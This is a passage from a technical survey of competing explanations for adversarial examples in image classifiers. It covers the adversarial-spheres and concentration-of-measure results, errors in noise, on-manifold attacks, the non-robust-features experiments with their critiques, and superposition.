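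Two of the oldest results in the field also show that frozen weights can't fully explain adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST with regularisation until they converged. At the minimum of such a regularised loss, the weight in any direction that the data never use is exactly zero, so none of its random initial value remains. An average distortion of 0.062 per pixel still reduced one classifier's accuracy on its training images to zero. Making the regularisation 10,000 times stronger raised the necessary distortion to only 0.14 and increased the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

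The other result concerns transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed for one network to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They computed perturbations for the first network and scaled them up to an average size of 0.1 per pixel. The perturbed images fooled the second network 43% of the time, while noise of the same size fooled it 2.7% of the time. Leftover random weights in two separately initialised networks would be unrelated, so a perturbation that exploited them in one network should have little effect on the other. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for the dimpled manifold model and hope that the common shape of the manifold will help to explain it. That shape determines which directions are perpendicular to the data, but there are hundreds of such directions even for MNIST,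 and the shape alone does not determine in which of them both networks are steep.

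## The view that classifiers also fail on the data manifold

On datasets whose manifold is known exactly, researchers have found that classifiers still make errors when an attacker has to stay on the manifold. Researchers disagree about how far an attacker must move an input to reach these errors, and whether high-dimensional geometry makes them unavoidable.

### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known by its earlier title *Adversarial Spheres*, studies classifiers on a simple synthetic problem. The inputs are points in 500-dimensional space. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and all points on a sphere are equally likely. The two spheres are the data manifold, and a point's distance from the centre is enough to classify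 it perfectly.

Their attack keeps each point on the manifold. It takes small steps that raise the network's loss, and after each step it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre. Every point it produces is therefore a valid input with its original label.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million new points without error. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart, so errors too rare for random sampling to find were still close to almost every point on the sphere. However, the other class's sphere is only 0.3 away, so 0.18 is more than half the distance to it.

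A simpler network shows how this can happen. It assigns a point to the inner sphere when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2<1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation and training determines the coefficients $\alpha_i$. The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.69, or 0.59, and 1. But a typical point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, which makes the sum depend on little more than the average coefficient. The network can therefore get practically every random point right with many of its coefficients out of range. An attacker turns a point on the inner sphere towards the coordinates whose coefficients are too large, until the sum exceeds 1.

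After training on a million points, the network had more than half of its coefficients out of range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on fresh points at every step, all 500 coefficients were in range by the end, and no adversarial examples remained on the manifold.

### Why rare errors can be close to almost everything

On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. For $n=500$ the standard deviation is 0.045, so about 95% of the sphere lies within 0.09 of the equator, whichever direction we pick as the pole.

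Suppose that a classifier's errors fill a cap, the part of the sphere above some height. A cap that holds 0.1% of the sphere starts 3.09 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of $3.09/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.14. Most points are near the equator, so they are about 0.14 from an error. In three dimensions, a cap with the same share starts at a height of 0.998, almost at the pole, and most of the sphere is far from it.

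Other arrangements of the errors are no better. By a classical result, an isoperimetric inequality, a cap is the set of a given size that lies furthest from the rest of the sphere on average. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that any classifier with error rate $\mu$ on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

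| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error, $n=500$ |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

To double the distance from 0.14 to 0.28, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from one in a thousand to about one in three billion. Three quite different architectures, trained on various amounts of data, all came close to the bound whenever their error rate was high enough to measure. The location of the networks' errors on this dataset is therefore not unusual, and only a much lower error rate would move the errors further away. Dimension matters a great deal, since the same training in fewer than 100 dimensions produced networks in which the attack found no errors.

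Mathematicians call this behaviour concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies within a short distance of any set that holds more than a negligible share of it. If natural images were concentrated, every image classifier with a realistic error rate would have adversarial examples, regardless of its training.

### Do natural images concentrate?

Natural images, unlike a sphere, don't extend equally in all directions. Gilmer and colleagues saw this in MNIST, where the digits vary much more in some directions than in others. They made a flat cut across the direction of greatest variation, so that 1% of the digits lay beyond it. If a classifier erred only beyond the cut, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error would be 6.59. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network, which had a slightly lower error rate of 0.7% but an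 average distance of only 1.3.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method for measuring concentration from data. For a set of errors $E$, let $E_\epsilon$ contain every point within $\epsilon$ of it. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ succeeds from exactly the points in $E_\epsilon$. The best robust accuracy open to any classifier with an error rate of at least $\alpha$ is therefore

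$$1-\min_{E:\;\mu(E)\ge\alpha}\mu(E_\epsilon),$$

where $\mu$ is the share of natural inputs in a set. Nobody can search every possible set. But each set that a search turns up shows that the data allow at least that much robustness, apart from sampling error.

For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and an error rate of about 5%, the best set from this first method allowed a robust accuracy of about 82%. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, considered only flat cuts, across directions in which the images vary widely. They found a cut with 5.22% of the images beyond it and only 6.28% either beyond it or within 8/255 of it, so the data allow a robust accuracy of 93.7%. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested has the same 5.22% error rate but a robust accuracy of zero, so concentration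 explains almost none of its loss of accuracy under attack.

The hypothetical classifier behind the 93.7% is a strange one, however. It gets everything right except for a block of images at one extreme, which may well be easy ones, and Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any training method could produce it. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the calculation ignores the labels altogether. Real classifiers tend to fail on images that people also find ambiguous. To measure ambiguity, they used a collection in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's label uncertainty is

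$$1-p_{\text{label}}+\max_{\text{other classes}}p,$$

where $p$ is the share of people who chose a class. It is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another class was equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other class. The average was below 0.1 for the whole test set, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust models misclassified.

Zhang and Evans then allowed only error sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a classifier with 8% ordinary error, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to 82%. The best model of the time reached 66%, and the best in Bunzel's more recent tally reaches 75.28%. The true gap may be larger, because a better search could raise the 82% estimate, just as the better search by Prescott and colleagues raised the earlier one. So ambiguous images probably account for part of the failure of the most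 robust models, but they can't explain why an ordinary network fails on every image.

### Errors in random noise

Concentration has a second application, to the random noise that researchers add to an image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a flat decision boundary at a distance $d$ from an image. Add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The noise may be very long in total, but its component towards the boundary is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. It crosses the boundary with probability $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

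$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes an error on a CIFAR-10 image 1% of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the image. The noise moves the image about $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54, which is more than 20 times as far.

This largely explains why random noise is usually harmless when much smaller perturbations are not. In the MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, the successful perturbations had a length of about 1.6. The harmless noise was longer, about 2.8, but it moved the image only about 0.1 in any given direction. If the boundary was roughly flat and 1.6 away, noise would almost never reach it.

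Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and ran an attack to find the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts, but individual images can deviate from it. In one photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma=0.08$ made an ImageNet network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. By the formula, the nearest such error should be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to choose any wrong class succeeded at 0.024. With a flat boundary at that distance, 38% of the noisy copies would be misclassified.

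Ford and colleagues also prove a theorem that assumes nothing about the boundary. If a classifier errs on a share $\mu<\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies of an image, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. For the five networks they measured, the median distance was close to this limit. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, and almost none of them fall near the clean image at the centre of the noise. For clean images, the argument relies on how well their measurements fit a flat boundary.

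The fit also has exceptions. The nearest errors of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were further away than the formula predicts, and an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise.

Noisy images also lie off the data manifold, so none of this contradicts the off-manifold view. A network that misclassifies 1% of noisy images will typically have adversarial examples nearby, even if its decision boundary has no peculiar shape. The off-manifold view therefore has to explain the errors on noisy images rather than a peculiar boundary, since the formula does not explain why those errors occur.

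### Attacks on an approximate manifold

An on-manifold attack on photographs needs an approximation of the manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, tried two approximations. In the first, they changed an image's latent code, the short list of numbers from which a generative network produces the image. They used a separate generative network for each image collection and applied the same gradient method to the codes and to the pixels. The table shows accuracy after each attack.

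| Collection | Training | Pixel attack | Latent-code attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The difference is large for adversarially trained networks. For ordinary networks, only the CIFAR-10 row in the table supports their conclusion, and the off-manifold pixel attack did better on MNIST and ImageNet.

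The conclusion also seems to contradict *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, where on-manifold examples from generative models were harder to find than ordinary ones. Much of the conflict comes from the attack budgets. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each value by 8/255, and the latent-code attack could change the code by 0.1. These budgets are in different units, and a small change to the code can alter the image a great deal, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The latent attack's success rate would rise with its budget, so the comparison depends on the budget the experimenters chose, which they based on the quality of the generated images. Adversarial training also prepares a network only for changes within the pixel budget, so larger changes unsurprisingly defeat it.

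The results also depend on how well the model approximates the manifold. The CIFAR-10 model produced blurred images even after slight changes to the code. Some of the classifier's errors may therefore come from the blur, which would take the images off the manifold of sharp photographs.

Their other approximation avoids the problem of units. For each class, they computed the directions in which the training images vary most and those in which they vary least. They then attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the same 2-norm budget in both cases. Accuracy fell to 12% when the attack could use only the 500 directions of greatest variation, and to 22% with the 500 directions of least variation. An unrestricted attack lowered it to 5.27%. (For an adversarially trained network, they report the same ordering under one heading, but the text below it assigns the two figures the other way round.)

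When the number of directions is equal, then, the directions in which images really vary are more dangerous. Shamir and colleagues needed much larger perturbations for their manifold attacks on CIFAR-10, but those attacks could use only 128 directions, so the two results are compatible. However, 500 directions is about 20 times Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of the dimension of CIFAR-10, and a flat set of directions ignores the manifold's curvature, so most of what Xiao and colleagues count as on-manifold movement may leave the true manifold.

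Training on one kind of attack did little to protect against the other. On MNIST, training on latent-code attacks raised accuracy against them to 96.78%, but accuracy against pixel attacks was still only 2.11%. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a model of normally distributed data, in which ordinary attacks concentrate on the directions of least variance. Ordinary adversarial training therefore mostly corrects the classifier in those directions.

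### Which errors are excusable?

An attacker who moves far enough along the manifold will eventually turn one class into another. Nobody can compute where that happens for photographs, but a program can for the Squiggles datasets of Kindermans and Staats. Each image shows a curve on a 60 × 60 pixel grid, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. The program turns a latent code into 100 points along a curve, then uses those points to compute both the image and its correct label. Attackers can therefore move anywhere on the manifold, and the experimenters recompute the true label afterwards.

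This also gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the network under attack. For any image, Kindermans and Staats estimated how far its code has to move before the true answer changes. An error on an image close to that point is excusable, because the curve in it either nearly crosses itself or only just does.

A standard image network trained on 66 million squiggles, about 55 times as many images as ImageNet has for training, classified 98.75% of new squiggles correctly. Most of its errors were excusable because they were on squiggles close to the true boundary. Measured in the latent code, 53% of the misclassified squiggles lay within 0.01875 of that boundary, compared with only 6% of ordinary squiggles.

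Next they attacked the latent code, with nine budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8. The most successful budget, 0.075, reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. A pixel attack with a 2-norm budget of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced it to 12.86%. The latent attack's errors were closer to the true boundary than typical squiggles, though not as close as the network's errors on unattacked images. The pixel attack worked on both easy and difficult squiggles, and many of the mistakes looked absurd.

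The 94.8% is probably too favourable to the network. Accuracy rose again at larger budgets, which would not have happened with a perfect attack, because a larger budget includes every move that a smaller one allows. The attack pushed the code towards the other answer, and with a large budget it often changed the true answer as well, or made the squiggle easier. A search that directly targeted disagreements between the network and the program might have found more of them.

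Kindermans and Staats also trained the network on squiggles with random noise of standard deviation 0.08 per pixel, which in effect thickened the manifold enough to include the attacked images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly near the true boundary. This result is less surprising given the formula of Ford and colleagues. Noise of that strength causes errors about 3% of the time when a flat boundary is 0.15 away, so training that brings errors in noise below 3% for most images should also protect them against perturbations of up to 0.15.

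Unlike the spheres results, the squiggles results thus tend to support the off-manifold view for most adversarial errors. The spheres never touch, so no point on them is a borderline case and every error there is a clear mistake. Errors on squiggles can be more excusable, because squiggles that cross themselves shade into squiggles that don't, much as a handwritten 1 can shade into a 7. A few of the attacked squiggles were misclassified even though they weren't close to the true boundary, and Kindermans and Staats regard these as truly adversarial.

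Nearly eliminating inexcusable errors also required an enormous amount of clean data. With about 33,000 training images, the network reached only 89.35% accuracy even without an attack. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy images from CIFAR-10, where data are scarcer. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. More pixels also make the task harder. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the squiggles and doubled the pixel budget to match, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack was 88.52%. They expect the defence to get even harder at higher resolutions, because the volume around the manifold that the training data must cover grows quickly.

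## The view that adversarial perturbations use real patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that natural images contain faint patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses these patterns, and an attacker succeeds by replacing one class's pattern with another's. On this account, natural data often contain information about the directions in which an attacker moves an image, whereas the off-manifold view holds that the data contain none.

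### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for two classes, with labels $y=\pm1$. A feature is any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 on natural data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each input from the permitted set $\Delta$:

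$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge0$.

A variant of the three-dimensional example shows how such a feature works. Suppose $x_1$ equals the label on 80% of inputs and its opposite on the other 20%, $x_2$ is irrelevant, and $x_3$ is always 0.01 for the positive class and −0.01 for the negative class. The usefulness of $x_1$ is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. The rescaled feature $100x_3$ has a usefulness of 1, the highest possible. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can lower the usefulness of $x_1$ only to 0.58 but can lower that of $100x_3$ to −1.

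A score of the form $x_1+c\,x_3$ classifies every natural input correctly only if $c$ is greater than 100. Training for accuracy therefore favours relying heavily on $x_3$, and changing $x_3$ by 0.02 then reverses the answer. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right on 80% of inputs and stays right on them under any perturbation budget below 1. No classifier has higher robust accuracy at a budget of 0.02, so in this example robustness lowers accuracy by 20 points.

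In the earlier example, all natural data had $x_3=0$, and the attacker moved the input into empty space. Here the natural data lie on two parallel planes, so an attack can start perpendicular to the manifold and still end on natural data. For example, changing $(1,0,0.01)$ into $(1,0,-0.01)$ produces a point that also occurs naturally, in the other class. If the attacker reverses the sign of $x_3$ on every input, $x_1$ and $x_3$ agree in sign on 20% of inputs instead of 80%. The attack can therefore be detected across the population, even though no single attacked input is abnormal.

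The example also fits the definition of an adversarial example poorly. The classifier's new answer is correct, because $(1,0,-0.01)$ always belongs to the negative class under the data distribution. It counts as an error only because a person who cannot see $x_3$ would keep the old label. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, since people decide which changes should not matter.

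They also analyse a smoother case, in which each class has a normal distribution, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier returns the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the coordinates vary independently, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance. For example, one coordinate might have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.005. The second predicts the class better, with 98% accuracy on its own compared with 84% for the first, and its weight is 400 compared with 1. Moving the second coordinate by 0.02 changes the score by 8, while the average score for the class with mean $\mu$ is 5.

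For small budgets, and in a slightly simplified version of the problem, they prove that adversarial training keeps the means but replaces the covariance by

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With $\lambda=100$, the two weights become 0.98 and 0.95, and the same move changes the score by only 0.02. The classifier has nearly stopped using the small coordinate, and its accuracy drops from about 99% to 84%.

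### Images stripped to robust features

Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to identify the features of images, since people can't list them by hand. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they recorded the outputs of the last layer before classification in an adversarially trained network. They then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen training image until its outputs at that layer matched the recorded ones. They gave the new image the label of the image whose outputs it matched. In principle, only the features that the adversarially trained network uses still predict the label in this collection. As a control, they built a second collection in the same way using a network trained without adversarial examples.

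They trained new networks on both collections without any attacks and tested them on the original test images, using 2-norm budgets.

| Training images | Training method | Unaltered test images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
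| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the data produced some robustness. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture, so the effect did not depend on copying the first network's weights. But the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Its robust accuracy was more than half as high at the smaller budget and less than a third as high at the larger.

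Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. At a 2-norm budget of 0.5, a network trained on robust images kept 18.93% robust accuracy, not far below the original figure. They also trained networks on robust images by contrastive learning. This method uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. With an ordinary classifier added on top, robust accuracy was 0.23% at 4/255 in the ∞-norm, a harder test because it allows 2-norm changes of up to 0.87. Li and colleagues conclude that removing features from the data is not enough unless the training also changes.

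### The wrong-label experiment

The better-known experiment of Ilyas and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on natural images.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image and perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the wrong class. To a person, every image now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

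They chose the wrong classes in two ways, at random and by a fixed rule. The rule moved each class to the next one on the list, so all images of one class received the same wrong label. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects. The 2-norm budgets were 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet.

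| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the more demanding test, because a network that learned from the visible content would assign nearly every test image to the next class. The CIFAR-10 network did this on only 16.2% of test images and classified 43.7% correctly. When Ilyas and colleagues instead computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on the resulting images assigned 65.5% of test images to the next class and classified 5.8% correctly.

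The same thing happens in the three-dimensional example. If an attacker reverses $x_3$ on every input and also reverses the labels, $x_3$ still matches the label every time, while $x_1$ matches it only 20% of the time. A new classifier that fits these data relies on $x_3$, so it will classify every natural input correctly.

The results with random labels need more caution. Visible features start out unrelated to the new label, so even a faint push towards the chosen class makes them slightly predictive of it, and a network can learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten features from a robust linear classifier. Training on those features alone gave 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the random labels, against 10% for guessing. With the fixed labels it gave only 6.81%, so visible features can't account for the fixed-label result.

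Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Goh and Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the experiment. The disagreement is over what the new network learned.

### Rival readings of the result

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, treats the result as a case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still did better than chance on the original test set. This is possible because a trained model's errors are not random. If it labels a horse on grass as a frog, a new network can learn from that label to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepts that the new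 network copies features from the old one, but replies that copying would help on natural images only if the copied features were useful there.

Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that does not rely on hidden patterns. In their dimpled manifold model, the first network's boundary runs a small distance $\epsilon$ below the cat images and $\epsilon$ above the guacamole images. The attack moves each cat down by $2\epsilon$ and each guacamole up by $2\epsilon$, and the experimenter swaps the labels. The boundary of a new network trained on these images must then lie above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamole. If the gap is again $\epsilon$, the new boundary is almost where the first network's was, and the new network will classify natural cats correctly. They add that this does not necessarily contradict the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

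This reading depends on where the new boundary settles. In the earlier example, natural data have $x_3=0$ and the first classifier's score is $x_1+20x_3$. Suppose also that $x_1$ is always 1 or −1. An attacker moves $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,0,-0.1)$ and labels it negative, then does the reverse for the other class. The original score fits the new training set perfectly. The score $-x_1$ also fits it perfectly, with a margin 20 times as wide, but is wrong on every natural input. The explanation from Shamir and colleagues requires training to produce the narrow-margin solution instead of the wide one. Their account of how boundaries form gives a reason why it might, but the wrong-label experiment alone can't distinguish a real pattern in $x_3$ from a copied boundary.

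### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network while carrying nothing another network can use. He trained a target network $f$ and ten further networks $f_i$ of the same design on CIFAR-10. His attack looks for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

$$L(f,x',t)+\tfrac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y),$$

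where $t$ is the wrong class and $y$ the true one. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten right. The table gives results for a budget of 8/255 in the ∞-norm. The last two columns come from repeating the wrong-label experiment with the fixed rule.

| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a newly trained network | New network gives the correct class | New network gives the next class |
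|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Adversarial examples without shared features are easy to find. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples use real patterns, so repairing a network's other faults would not remove every adversarial example. They also point to their finding that a new network learns more from the perturbations than from the visible content. This held for their own 2-norm attacks and, by a smaller margin, when Nakkiran repeated the experiment with a standard 2-norm attack (33.2% against 27.3%). But with the standard attack in the table, the new network learned more from the visible content.

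Nakkiran's result is also hard to explain on the geometric reading. His perturbations push images across the target network's boundary almost as reliably as standard ones do. If that reading were right, a new network trained on the perturbed images should also recover the boundary, but it did not. Shamir and colleagues could answer that his perturbations move images in other directions, but they would then have to explain why only some directions let a new network copy the boundary.

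Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every distribution has such features. In the example with $x_3=0$, $x_1+20x_3$ always equals $x_1$ on natural data, so it is as useful as $x_1$. It also counts as non-robust, although the data contain no pattern in $x_3$. Goh, in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), calls such features contaminated because they mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows contaminated features, but argue that the wrong-label experiment rules them out as the main explanation, since a network trained on reversed contaminated features would attach the robust part to the wrong class. The strength of this argument depends on how well they answer the geometric reading.

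### Which networks share a perturbation

If perturbations use real patterns, that would explain why they transfer between networks, which the off-manifold view leaves open. Networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses a feature in one would reverse it in the others. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-label images attacked with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also the ones that, when trained on ordinary data, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and networks trained on them learn nothing useful.

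Li and colleagues found a limit to this view when they compared supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that don't: contrastive learning, masked image modelling (where a network fills in hidden parts of an image) and diffusion (where it removes noise). Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. If non-robust features were equally available to every learner, the training method should matter less.

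Li and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10 twice, once from an ordinary supervised network and once from a robust one, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained on each version with all four methods. For the label-free methods, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's outputs. They divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training and are not truly useful.

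The comparison puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. An image rebuilt from an ordinary network still mostly resembles the random image it started from, whose visible content has nothing to do with its label. A method that doesn't use labels is likely to represent that visible content and ignore the faint pattern, even if the pattern predicts the class perfectly, as $x_3$ does. The images rebuilt from the robust network look like the class on their label, so the same method does well on them. The low ratio therefore doesn't show that the patterns are absent from natural data. The transfer results, however, show that the data alone do not determine which patterns a network learns.

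### Superposition

One proposed explanation for how a network turns many faint changes into a confident wrong answer is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Here, "feature" means a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, and the layer's output is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. At most $n$ directions can be at right angles to each other in $n$ dimensions, so if a layer stores $k>n$ features, some must overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. This interference does little harm on natural inputs as long as each feature is absent most of the time, because few features are active together and the network can learn to ignore weak signals. But an attacker can activate many features at once so that the interference adds up.

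*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made the connection with adversarial examples in very small networks, but left open how much it matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the idea further. Their toy network compresses 100 input features $x$ into 20 numbers and tries to recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\max(0,\;W^\top h+b).$$

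Each column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Before the threshold, the network's reading of feature $i$ is $\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j$, plus a constant. If the 100 columns have length 1 and are spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps $(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$ add up over $j$ to 100/20, or 5. An input perturbation of length $L$ can change the reading by up to $\sqrt5\,L$, or about $2.2L$, compared with $L$ in a network without overlaps. A random perturbation typically changes it by a tenth as much, about $0.22L$.

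Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks and varied how often each feature was present. Rarer features led to more superposition. They attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as an average input and measured the error in the recovered features. The error rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, produced networks with less superposition. But many of these networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

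The arrangement also bears on transfer. Suppose that two networks each store five features in two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The first has them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. In the first network, the perturbation that most raises the reading of feature 1 changes the five inputs in the proportions

$$(1,\;0.31,\;-0.81,\;-0.81,\;0.31).$$

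In the second it is $(1,-0.81,0.31,0.31,-0.81)$. These two perturbations are orthogonal, so the best attack on the first network does not change the second network's reading of feature 1. If the features were in the same order around both pentagons, the attack would transfer completely, even if one pentagon were rotated relative to the other. Superposition therefore predicts that attacks transfer only between networks that arrange their features similarly. To explain the high transfer rates of standard attacks, supporters of the superposition account also have to show that training on the same data produces similar arrangements.

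Superposition is compatible with the view that adversarial perturbations use real patterns in the data. In the pentagon, 40% of the perturbation's squared length is a real increase in feature 1, and the rest is interference. In the network with 100 features, that share would be 20%. A new network trained on such perturbations with the wrong labels could learn from the real part. Gorton and Lewis explain the wrong-label experiment in a similar way, but they did not test the explanation.

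Their evidence from realistic networks is weaker. They took ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training. Nobody can count the features in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's outputs by combining a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. But a network that had only stopped using the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues would also have fewer features to rebuild, so this result does not show that interference caused the earlier errors.

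A strong attack also raised the average number of active dictionary entries in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. This is consistent with the attack activating many features at once, but it could also happen because attacked images produce unusual outputs, which an autoencoder fitted to ordinary outputs needs more entries to describe. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18 to test whether robustness changed too, so they could not determine how much of the network's vulnerability superposition explains.

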